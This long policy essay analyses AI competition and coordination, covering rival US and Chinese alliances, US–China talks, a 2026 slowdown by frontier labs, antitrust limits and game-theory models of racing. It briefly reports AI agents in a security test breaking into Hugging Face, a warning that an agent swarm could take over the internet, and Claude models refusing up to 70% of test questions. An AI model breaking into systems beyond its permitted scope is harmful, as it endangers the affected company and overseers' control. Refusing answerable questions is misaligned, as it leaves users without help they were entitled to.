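China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization before Pax Silica existed, but an earlier American move could still have prompted the proposal. Premier Li Qiang announced it on 26 July 2025, two months after the Abu Dhabi campus was announced and three days after the White House published an AI plan that called for exporting American chips, models and software to allies. Three days is too short a time to devise an international organisation, and this one followed naturally from China's earlier AI initiatives. The Gulf deals might have encouraged Li, but no Chinese statement links them to the proposal.

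The date of the founding also has an ordinary explanation. China holds a large AI conference in Shanghai every July. Li made his proposal at the 2025 conference, and 29 countries signed in Shanghai as the 2026 one was opening. If Pax Silica had hurried the founding, the signing would probably have come before the 2026 conference.

Pax Silica may have affected China's recruiting. The organisation had grown from 29 members to 37 by late November, mostly developing countries, among them Malaysia, Vietnam and Brazil, according to The Standard. That looks like the formation of a counter-alliance, as Snyder's model predicts. Yet Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution offers an explanation that doesn't depend on provocation. He told The Korea Times that Washington already has a network of allies, whereas Beijing has to court other countries if it wants a coalition. If he is right, China would have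 recruited just as hard without Pax Silica, and would have talked just as much about openness, because openness is what it can offer potential members.

It also has models and money to offer. At the launch Xi promoted open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The research lab AidData found that China's official lenders and donors had by then supported projects that use or enable AI in at least 77 low- and middle-income countries. Much of that spending must have come before December 2025. But The Straits Times reported that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to some of its best models, which would be odd timing if competition with Pax Silica were driving China's generosity. Such limits would probably weaken the organisation's main attraction, and they suggest that Beijing's security worries conflict with its diplomacy.

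China's official and semi-official statements are consistent throughout. The foreign ministry rejects exclusive groupings while promoting its own inclusive one. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily ten days after the signing, accuses the signatories of building an exclusive small circle and blockading the AI supply chain. By the standard set earlier, these statements are protests, not provoked acts. They do suggest that Beijing has chosen to compete for members by presenting its group as the inclusive alternative to the American one, which is easier if the American group really is exclusive.

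### Washington's letter

The clearest response to a pooling pact in this record came from the United States. The State Department's draft letter to the 35 signatories of the June declaration, which leaked in August 2026, warned that membership in Pax Silica "cannot be held alongside" membership in initiatives with conflicting expectations, according to The Straits Times. The letter did not name China, but an American official explained it by pointing to China's competing framework, and Kazakhstan's decision to join both groups had alarmed Washington.

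China's pact provoked the United States into demanding exclusivity, and the evidence of cause is much better here than for China's organisation. The draft came a few weeks after a rival group was founded and would make little sense without one, and an official gave the group's founding as the reason. But the United States had its own reasons to want loyal suppliers of minerals, and part of the aim was to deny China resources. A rival's response can also turn an open pact into a closed one, which by the earlier calculation makes its members look more hostile to everyone outside.

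Reuters could not establish when the letter would go out or whether officials would change it first. The State Department later gave much the same warning in public. The warning does not seem to have stopped China's group from growing, though nobody knows how many more would have joined without it.

### States that hedge

Kazakhstan's AI minister went to Washington in June to join Pax Silica and to Shanghai three weeks later to co-found the Chinese organisation. The country has minerals and cheap electricity, and both the United States and China seek closer ties with it. Its government has signed an investment deal worth up to $10 billion involving Nvidia for a "data center valley", and its officials say Chinese direct investment reached a record $2.8 billion in 2025, according to The Korea Times. In late November The Standard still described Kazakhstan as belonging to both groups. Letting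 it stay keeps Washington's access to its minerals but makes the State Department's threat of expulsion less credible to other countries hedging between the two powers.

Singapore has been more cautious. It signed Pax Silica at the start and the San Francisco Declaration in November, and officials have said they are considering the Chinese organisation. The American rule, which covered Singapore, came four days after the second signing. Within days, Singapore's prime minister talked to Chinese leaders about AI in health care and manufacturing. Nothing suggests this was a protest, and Singapore had long tried to work with both countries' technology.

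Indonesia joined the Chinese group and wants the benefits of both. Mari Pangestu, a senior economic adviser to its government, said the country should be able to "choose the best system". Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil are all members of the Chinese group, and all now need American licences for advanced chips. Washington gave smuggling as its reason, and Thailand and Singapore are on the list too, so membership was probably not the criterion. But a government that finds American chips harder to get has one more reason to stay on good terms with China.

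Hedging makes both pacts weaker signals because a state that signs one may also sign the other. Beijing therefore cannot infer from Singapore's signature on a declaration that Singapore would join an embargo. This may be why Beijing courts members instead of punishing them, at least over AI. It got its AI dialogue with Australia within days of the San Francisco Declaration, and if it can get such talks by asking, it gains little from threats.

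### What each commitment cost

The commitments on both sides differ greatly in how much they burdened the parties that made them, and so in how much a rival could learn from them.

| Commitment | What it requires | What it has cost |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch and Japanese controls (2023) | Licences, by law, for listed chipmaking machines | Lost sales, after a rush of Chinese orders, and the risk of retaliation |
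| Gulf data centres (from 2025) | Building, powering and supplying the sites | Very large sums, which the owners expect to earn back |
| Pax Silica (December 2025) | Nothing that binds the signatories | Reputation, and some annoyance in Beijing |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (July 2026) | Membership of a formal organisation | Little, except American displeasure for states that want both |
| San Francisco Declaration (November 2026) | Working groups, and help in enforcing each member's own rules | Officials' time so far |
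| US rule on remote access (November 2026) | Licences, by law, for chips in many foreign data centres | Sales, and friction with at least three partners |

The San Francisco Declaration commits its participants to little. They reaffirm cooperation on enforcing their "respective policies", according to the text in Tulsa Today, so each government decides its own policies and none has to adopt a new control. Sixteen members of Pax Silica did not sign, including the Netherlands, home of the most important maker of chipmaking machines, and Taiwan, home of the most important maker of advanced chips. Both already restrict exports to China, so their absence is not a sign of leniency, but it means the declaration added nothing to the part of the coalition that China would find hardest to replace. The signing took place at a "founders retreat", so some members may not have been invited.

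China retaliated against the legally binding controls but only complained about the two declarations. The Abu Dhabi campus was the most expensive commitment and drew no known retaliation, which is evidence against the idea that cost alone determines whether a rival retaliates. China may have retaliated against the Dutch, Japanese and American rules because, unlike the campus, they took something from it. The cases are few and all involve one rival and one coalition leader, so the two explanations are hard to tell apart.

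Washington's warning to hedgers could make signatures more informative. If a state had to give up the Chinese organisation, and perhaps Chinese investment, to stay in Pax Silica, Beijing could read its continued membership as a sign that it was willing to take sides. Washington would have to enforce the choice for this to work, and it would probably lose some members it wants.

### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

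China and the United States were negotiating during most of this period. China was the first to announce an AI dialogue, after the May 2026 summit, when CSIS found no matching American statement. Officials discussed AI at trade consultations in September, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive. Days later, after Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue, with the next meeting due by November, and a channel for the two countries to warn each other about serious AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that trade and military talks were also continuing.

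China proposed the talks five months after Pax Silica began. In October, while protesting against the ban on its AI products in American agencies, it asked Washington to make good use of the talks. Beijing has reasons to want them whatever it thinks of the pact, since its officials also fear accidents and regular meetings give it a place to complain about chips. So the talks show that the pooling pact did not end cooperation, but not that China was indifferent to it.

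Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted at the time that nobody had said which incidents would justify using the channel. It was still not operating in mid-November, and VOA reported that officials had relied on direct contact between senior figures. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), the public did not know on 17 November who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. A state gives up almost nothing by announcing such a channel, but sending the first warning would require it to admit that one of its own systems had gone wrong.

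It is unclear whether the November round took place. On 10 November, Bessent said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The leaders met on 19 November and discussed AI. Bessent, Trump and the Chinese state news agency afterwards described the results as the understanding on military decisions and a promise of further work, and none of them mentioned a separate session or shared testing methods.

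Neither the American nor the Chinese government has promised to slow AI development. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. On 20 November he announced that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails", without saying what they would restrict or when. China's commerce ministry speaks of giving equal weight to development and security. According to the state news agency, Xi spoke of preventing risks and keeping AI under human control. Neither position rules out building as fast as possible. So far the understandings between the two governments cover how armies use AI and how officials warn each other about accidents, and a developer in either country could comply with all of them without delaying any training runs.

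## How AI companies respond when competitors cooperate

Neither Washington nor Beijing has promised to slow AI development, but several American companies say they want to. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September 2026. A company has fewer ways than a state to retaliate against a pact. It cannot embargo minerals, so its main options are to race, to win over customers and staff, or to complain to courts and politicians. Competition law also limits what companies, unlike governments, may promise one another.

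### Four kinds of company cooperation

The lightest kind of cooperation is sharing safety information. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to tell one another about threats, worrying capabilities and flaws in their models. Members can do this and still compete as hard as before, so companies outside the Forum have little reason to respond.

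An outsider has more reason to respond when the shared information is about it. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to share information about Chinese firms that copied their models through *distillation*, or training a cheaper model on a stronger model's answers. A safety forum was thus also being used to keep rivals from copying its members' models. When the White House made a similar accusation later that month, the Chinese embassy in Washington objected that the United States was suppressing Chinese companies without justification. Beijing had few obvious ways to punish the three firms, since none of them offers its models in China. A firm that copies models can respond by disguising its accounts better or by doing more of its own research, and outside observers would see neither.

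OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in the summer of 2025 and published the results that August. Each relaxed some of its safeguards so that the other could test its models properly. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test for invented facts, which avoided errors but made the models less useful. Letting a competitor publish one's weaknesses is a modestly credible signal, because a firm with more to hide would lose more by it. But the tests covered models already on sale, and neither firm made promises about future models. Also in August, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's commercial access to Claude, accusing it of breaking the terms of service.

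Compute deals between competitors involve far more money. In October 2025 Anthropic agreed to use up to a million of Google's AI chips, although Google's Gemini competes with Claude. Google promised capacity, and neither firm promised to share models or slow down. Eleven days later OpenAI signed a $38 billion compute contract with Amazon. Despite the timing, this was probably not a response to Anthropic's deal, because negotiators could hardly have put together a contract of that size in eleven days. A better explanation for the date is that, between the two deals, OpenAI renegotiated its agreement with Microsoft, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's compute.

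The last kind, a joint pledge to slow down, is the only one that would directly cost members their lead.

### The slowdown episode of 2026

In July 2026 AI researchers, some employed by competing companies, published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. More than 1,300 computer scientists had signed by September, according to Fudenberg and Koh. OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, a signatory, wanted the labs to design mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

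That month, AI agents in an OpenAI security test also broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its own training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). By 19 August all the frontier developers seemed to have paused, although they had no formal agreement. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the lull to a caution period in motor racing, when drivers may not overtake. In a letter dated 4 September (New York State Assembly, 2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the laboratories to work together.

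Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then set out a plan. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that AI was advancing faster because it was helping to build its successors, and that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the internet. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and its training.
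2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step whatever its rivals did, and Altman promised the same within hours. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right". He later added that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to the same article. That would slow only releases, and rivals would not know how far the others had progressed. ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and cited Meta's own delay of a model over safety and security.

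The US government was mostly hostile. On 14 September President Trump posted repeatedly against the proposal and dismissed fears of existential risk as a scam, according to 김 in *오픈AI "앤스로픽·구글 딥마인드와 AI 안전 협력 중*. On 29 September the White House got the laboratories to sign a voluntary accord to police themselves. By the end of November there was no new law and no real enforcement, according to *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios article reposted by Ya Libnan.

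On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei asked Congress for mandatory risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). Under his proposal, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. Anthropic had already adopted a 14-day version and delayed pretraining (the longest and most expensive stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks. Hours after Amodei published this, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories share a limit on how far AI may surpass people and raise it only after proving their safeguards. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact. Some politicians thought these measures too weak. Representative Greg Casar, who along with Senator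 Bernie Sanders wants to outlaw superintelligence, replied that laws were better than blog posts, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

### What rivals did with releases, training and money

Rivals matched words and procedures far more readily than they gave up models or money.

| What a company did | What it looks like | What else could explain it |
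|---|---|---|
| OpenAI promised embedded evaluators (12 September) | Matching | Pressure after the Hugging Face attack, and safety talks between the firms that had begun weeks earlier |
| OpenAI paused training (July) | Restraint | Its own agents' break-in, two months before Amodei's essay |
| Anthropic released one new model on 22 September and two on 9 November | Indifference to its own appeal | All three models were probably well advanced by 12 September |
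| Google released four Gemini 4 models from mid-October to 18 November | Speeding up | The same |
| Anthropic delayed pretraining from November to January | Leading by example | Worries about theft of the model's weights |

The clearest case of matching is the commitment on evaluators, which Altman copied by name on the day Amodei made it. But in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a blog post broadly sympathetic to slowing down, thezvi argues that neither company has given evaluators the full access it promised, because both have intellectual property to hide. OpenAI may therefore also have matched Anthropic in falling short of the commitment.

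Amodei explains this kind of matching as a "Race to the Top". When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some safety practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that those companies then become much more interested in the practice, almost without fail. Amodei has an obvious interest in this story, but the mechanism is real. It works only when practices are visible and easy enough to copy. The same blog post objects that Anthropic has to stay near the front for this to work, which also pushes its rivals to race.

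Release dates are poor evidence of how companies respond when competitors cooperate. A company that releases a model in October probably decided to train it before September. Google's four releases therefore show that it did not hold back finished products, but not that it sped up because others were slowing down. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), the source for those releases, is a partisan repost that presents Google as continuing while Anthropic slows down. Thezvi's *AI #196* reports that OpenAI also released two models in November. The start dates of training runs would be much better evidence, but outsiders rarely know them.

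Anthropic's delay is hard for outsiders to verify. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule, and that Anthropic alone decides when to resume. Anthropic had already mentioned the delay among the risks to investors in the prospectus for its share sale, filed on 26 October. Tech Trenches concedes that this makes the claim more believable, because a company that lies in a prospectus faces legal penalties. But the prospectus doesn't oblige Anthropic to keep waiting.

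A six-week delay is a real sacrifice if Amodei is right that American frontier laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, since it would use up nearly half of a three-month lead. But smaller research projects continued and will make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Amodei describes the measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. A rival that wanted to exploit the delay would need to know whether it will last six weeks or six months.

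Spending shows no sign of restraint. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public, and Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that xAI had raised $20 billion to expand its infrastructure and develop AI. But the companies planned these sums long before September, and could spend the new money on security or serving customers. There is also no public way to compare the laboratories' speed. In November OpenAI suggested tracking *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, but its chief scientist acknowledged that laboratories calculate it differently.

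The clearest gains for an outsider came when a company stopped serving customers. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign access to two of its best models, a restriction that lasted about 18 days. Chinese models' share of American firms' usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, rose from about 11% before February to more than 30% a week, peaking at 46%, according to AI Central's *Tug-of-War*. One start-up, Lindy, moved all its traffic to the Chinese developer DeepSeek during the ban. The ban was only part of the cause, because the Chinese models also cost 60% to 90% less than the best American ones. Still, the episode suggests that Chinese developers could profit from an American slowdown by picking up customers, without speeding up their own work.

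Chinese laboratories have little reason to join a pact to slow AI development on present terms. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls, and Diario TI adds that he wants to limit China's remote access to data centres. A Chinese laboratory would therefore see its competitors agreeing to slow down while also restricting its access to technology. Amodei connects the two because the controls protect the lead that lets American companies slow down. To outsiders, the arrangement looks like a way for those companies to slow down without losing that lead.

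### Promises that depend on a rival

Some companies have tried to avoid the disadvantage of slowing alone by making their promise conditional. Lawfare quotes a market-leading company as expecting to "slow down or temporarily pause" if others near the frontier verifiably did the same. Anthropic made such a pledge in June 2026. Tech Trenches mocked it at the time as one Anthropic would never have to keep, because at least one rival would always refuse. Such a promise commits a company to nothing if companies can't check each other, but it is still useful if every leading company makes it and each can check the others, because then none has to slow down first.

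OpenAI made an unusual promise in its Charter, its 2018 statement of principles. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most valuable work better than people) before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

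If rivals believed this promise, they would have less reason to cut corners. They would have less to fear from OpenAI at the end of the race, and they would gain by being visibly careful, because only a careful project qualifies for help. OpenAI's withdrawal would also leave fewer competitors, which makes the race safer in Armstrong and colleagues' model. But the promise also rewards a rival for getting close to AGI quickly.

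The trigger makes the clause hard to rely on. OpenAI judges for itself whether the other project is close, careful and well-intentioned, and it faces no stated penalty for judging wrongly. To invoke the clause, its managers would have to tell investors that a competitor was ahead and trustworthy. The clause is even harder to rely on when rivals are nearly equal. Suppose OpenAI thinks that it and Anthropic each have a 60% chance of building AGI within two years. Anthropic meets the example trigger, but OpenAI could reply that Anthropic has not got there "before we do", and Anthropic could say the same about OpenAI.

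OpenAI has never publicly declared the condition met. Its proposal of 30 November 2026 would instead have every laboratory keep competing under the same ceiling. Investors would find that easier to accept than one company's withdrawal, but the laboratories would have to agree on the ceiling, which the law may not allow.

### What competition law lets firms promise

American law lets any company slow down on its own, but competitors that agree to slow down together may violate antitrust law, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrict competition. Courts look mainly at the effect on the market, whatever the firms' motives. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI chiede al Congresso USA se rallentare l’IA è legale* explains that a joint pause could look like a cartel restricting supply.

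Firms cannot defend an agreement against an antitrust challenge simply by arguing that it makes people safer. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down a professional rule that barred engineers from competitive bidding. The engineers had argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. Joint delay has also been challenged. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to hold back pollution-control technology, and they settled without admitting it. The carmakers had allegedly delayed a safety improvement, whereas the AI laboratories want to slow down the hazard. A court might care about that difference, but no company wants to risk a lawsuit to find out.

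Cooperation short of a slowdown is easier to defend. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that joint testing, information sharing and pooled resources could reduce catastrophic risks, but that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter firms even when the benefits are clear. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety* reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for an antitrust waiver, according to its policy chief, Chris Lehane. Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by October AI companies were asking Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The two positions are consistent because the September talks were about safety work, while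 the exemption would cover an agreement to slow down.

*Coordinated Pausing*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes four versions of a joint pause. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree with each other to pause, accept an auditor whose findings on one model would require them all to pause, or obey a law that required a pause. The second and third are agreements between competitors and carry the most legal risk. The voluntary pause is the legally safest version that companies can adopt themselves, but it also binds them least. Competition law therefore pushes companies towards what they did in September, when they published essays and posts that rivals could echo without signing anything.

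By 21 September, a lawsuit had accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow down, at the expense of paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI*, 2026). Rivals may lawfully copy one another's public decisions if each decides for itself. The plaintiffs therefore need evidence of an agreement, and a defendant could point to the models that kept coming out as evidence against one.

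Congress could remove the obstacle. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow exemption for sharing information on loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data from American models. Sponsors added it to the annual defence bill, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*. The exemption would cover the Frontier Model Forum's efforts to prevent copying, but not a joint pause. If it passes in that form, American firms will have clearer permission to act together against Chinese firms than to slow down together, and a Chinese developer could conclude that American cooperation is aimed at it.

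### Whether the incumbents are protecting themselves

Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said the companies' request for an exemption sounded like "moat digging". White House adviser David Sacks called Amodei's legislative plan "regulatory capture", because large labs can absorb the fixed costs of compliance and small ones can't. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, dismissed the exemption request as a ruse. Amodei replies that his rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, but he doesn't say where the line falls.

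Critics also point to a financial motive. The Semafor journalist Reed Albergotti thinks a slowdown would suit the labs because each new model costs far more than the last and investors want profits. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts the regulatory capture theory, because capture usually happens over years behind closed doors, while this debate is happening in public, before a wary electorate. Both views appear in the Chinese edition of UA.News' article *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. If Albergotti is right, the companies' willingness to slow down reveals little about their concern for safety, just as building a profitable data centre reveals little about their resolve, because they would have a financial reason to do either.

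Economists have a standard model of when competitors would choose to do less research if they cooperated. In d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (1988), two firms first choose how much research to do to lower their production costs, then compete for customers. A share of each firm's cost saving, called the *spillover*, also goes to its competitor for free.

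Whether two firms do more or less research when they choose it jointly depends on the spillover, β, the share of a firm's research gains that also reaches its competitor. If β is below 0.5, a firm's research mostly hurts its competitor, so the two firms do less research when they decide together. Above 0.5, research mostly helps the competitor. Firms acting alone then do too little because so much of the benefit goes to the other firm, and firms acting together do more. The return on research is proportional to 2 − β for a firm deciding alone and to 1 + β for two deciding together, and the two are equal when β is 0.5.

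Suppose that the first buyer would pay 10 more than the initial production cost, that the price falls by 1 with each unit sold, and that *x* units of research cost *x*². The model then gives these results for each firm:

| Spillover | Research, deciding alone | Research, deciding together | Profit, alone | Profit, together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 12.3 | 13.2 |
| 0.8 | 1.8 | 3.1 | 16.2 | 17.4 |

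The top row shows the outcome critics fear. The firms cut research by 40%, earn more and sell less, even though they still compete for customers. This model contains no disasters, so slower research can only harm the public. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, where disasters can happen, the same joint restraint can make both firms and everyone else better off. Whether a slowdown is a cartel or a precaution therefore depends on how dangerous the next AI models are, and the companies and their critics disagree about that.

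The model also shows how a non-cooperating firm responds when its competitor does more research, which is roughly the position of an outsider facing a pooling pact. With a spillover of 0.2, the firm cuts its own research by about 0.19 units for each unit the competitor adds, because it expects to lose customers and has less to gain from lower costs. With a spillover of 0.8, it adds about 0.10 units, because the competitor's progress makes its own business larger. So outsiders invest less when little of a pact's research leaks out and more when a lot does, without hostility on either side.

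Nobody has measured the spillover for frontier AI, meaning how much one developer's research benefits its competitors. Freedom Bunker reports Amodei's estimate that American laboratories are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, which suggests that ideas spread quickly. But if a model earns most of its money in its first few months, a competitor that learns the method half a year later gains much less of the benefit.

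### How outsiders reacted in other industries

Share prices offer one test of how an alliance affects firms outside it. When an alliance is announced, rivals' shares should fall if investors expect the partners to become tougher competitors, and rise if they expect competition to soften. *Arms Race or Détente?* (Oxley, Sampson and Silverman, 2009) examined research alliances in telecommunications and electronics and found that some rivals gained value when direct competitors allied, suggesting that investors expected softer competition. The gains could also mean that the announcement made the whole technology look more promising. In either case, share prices reflect what investors expected, not what the rivals did next.

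The method works badly for the AI episode. Anthropic's shares rose 16% on the day Amodei announced the delay, according to UA.News, but the stock joined a major share index the same day, which forced some funds to buy it. Anthropic's share price also cannot show what investors thought the delay would do for Google.

Research spending is a more direct measure of how a rival responds. In 1987 fourteen American chipmakers founded Sematech, a research consortium, with government money, partly in response to Japanese competition. Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-Tech R&D Subsidies*, compared members with American chipmakers outside it and estimated that membership had reduced members' own research spending by about $300 million. They concluded that members had stopped duplicating one another's work. But the comparison would have shown the same gap if outsiders had spent more because the consortium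 worried them. Telling these explanations apart would require firms that the consortium did not affect, which are hard to find in an industry with a handful of leaders, like chips then or AI now.

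## Strategies that depend on how rivals respond

Governments have to choose policies on superintelligence without knowing how outsiders will respond to a pact. Their advisers have proposed four broad strategies, each relying on a different response. A coalition of democracies could build a lead and then offer its rivals terms. Each superpower could threaten to sabotage the other's project if it got too close. Middle powers could unite to stop both superpowers. Finally, the competitors could bind themselves in one agreement.

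### Build a lead, then offer terms

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) called for an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would secure its AI supply chain, scale up quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking machines. The proposal combines a pooling pact with a denial pact. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority, while offering a share of AI's benefits to countries that support its strategy to promote democracy. Amodei compares the offer to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme that shared civilian nuclear technology. As more countries accepted, the worst adversaries would become isolated, until they too were better off giving up the competition than fighting a stronger opponent.

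Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wants a lead over rivals mainly for safety. In "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), he argues that a coalition two years ahead could stop for six months to make its systems safe, while one only two months ahead could not. He thinks a treaty between nearly equal rivals would collapse because either side could break out of it and win. So he wants the United States to get ahead first and then enforce safety rules on everyone else, as he thinks it did with nuclear weapons.

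Both versions expect the rival to tolerate the coalition's growing strength, fail to match it, and then accept the terms. Suppose continuing to compete is worth 2 to the rival, while a share of the benefits is worth 5 if the coalition keeps its word and nothing if it doesn't. The rival should accept only if it thinks the coalition is more than 40% likely to keep its word. A bigger lead might cut the value of competing to 1, which would lower that threshold to 20%, but it also makes the promise harder to believe. Respondents in Cebul and colleagues' survey trusted a powerful state's assurances less, and in Stafford and Trager's model a leader that gets too far ahead stops sharing. The strategy works only if the value of competing falls faster than the rival's trust in the coalition.

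China's behaviour since 2022 is evidence about the early stages of the strategy. Beijing has neither passively accepted its growing disadvantage nor become isolated. But the United States has done little to make the offer the strategy depends on, so this evidence covers only China's response to the threat, not how China would respond to generous terms from a much stronger coalition.

### Why a visible lead could invite an attack

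In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark calls the entente strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security interests, whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) makes a similar argument from premises that supporters of a race accept. If superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and rival governments know this, they will see an American project as a threat to their survival, in particular because superintelligence might let the United States destroy their nuclear weapons before they could retaliate.

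A nuclear-armed rival would not want a full-scale war, but it might risk a limited strike on data centres or chip factories, by cyberattack or with conventional weapons, and hope to contain the consequences. It could also keep pace by stealing the project's research. If the United States prevents theft, it removes the peaceful way to catch up and gives the rival more reason to strike. Tight security would probably also concentrate the project in fewer places, making it easier to hit.

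Katzke and Futerman see three ways the United States might escape this trap, and find a problem with each. The rival might not understand what superintelligence means, but then there would be no race to win. The United States might hide its progress, but a project that large is hard to hide. Or the rival might think it had a good chance of winning, but then the race would be close and the leader would have no time for safety.

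In one example, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if it holds back. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. This comparison leaves out the risk that the project provokes a war. If a war would be just as bad and its chance is above about 11%, the total risk of building exceeds 20%, and holding back is safer.

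Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, object that Aschenbrenner assumes the United States could reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war. He must then assume that it could intimidate Beijing, or disarm and overthrow its government without unacceptable losses. But they also give the best reply to Katzke and Futerman: policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and a strike might not destroy the programme. They find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war over seemingly harmless activity by a nuclear-armed rival, and cite Burdette and Demelash's work for the research organisation RAND. Still, the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might take that risk again if it could see that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself.

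The earlier evidence mostly supports the sceptics for now. States have rarely started wars to prevent an alliance, and when the gains and risks are compared, a rival that can still race usually does better by racing than by sabotage. The players of Intelligence Rising attacked late, when they thought the next turn would decide the game. An entente is therefore likely to provoke a race long before it provokes an attack, and the danger of attack grows as the strategy succeeds.

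### Whether the rival would race anyway

Supporters of racing often say that the rival will race whatever the democracies do. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) disputes this in three steps, using payoffs to one state. These payoffs are meant as rough rankings.

| | What supporters of racing assume | After counting the dangers of a race | After doubting that the winner dominates |
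|---|---|---|---|
| **Neither side races** | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **Only this state races** | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| **Only the rival races** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Both race** | 2 | 1 | 1 |

In the first column, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and each gets 2 instead of 3. In the last column, racing alone brings no extra gain, but a government with any doubt about its rival would still race, because racing is never worse than holding back and is better if the rival races.

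Their case also depends on their claim that racing makes the rival more likely to race. Suppose a rival that sees racing is certain to race too. Racing then yields 1, while holding back yields 3 if the rival also holds back and 0 if it races. Holding back is therefore better if the rival is more than one-third likely to do the same. The payoffs are the same as before, but the rival's choice now depends on what it sees.

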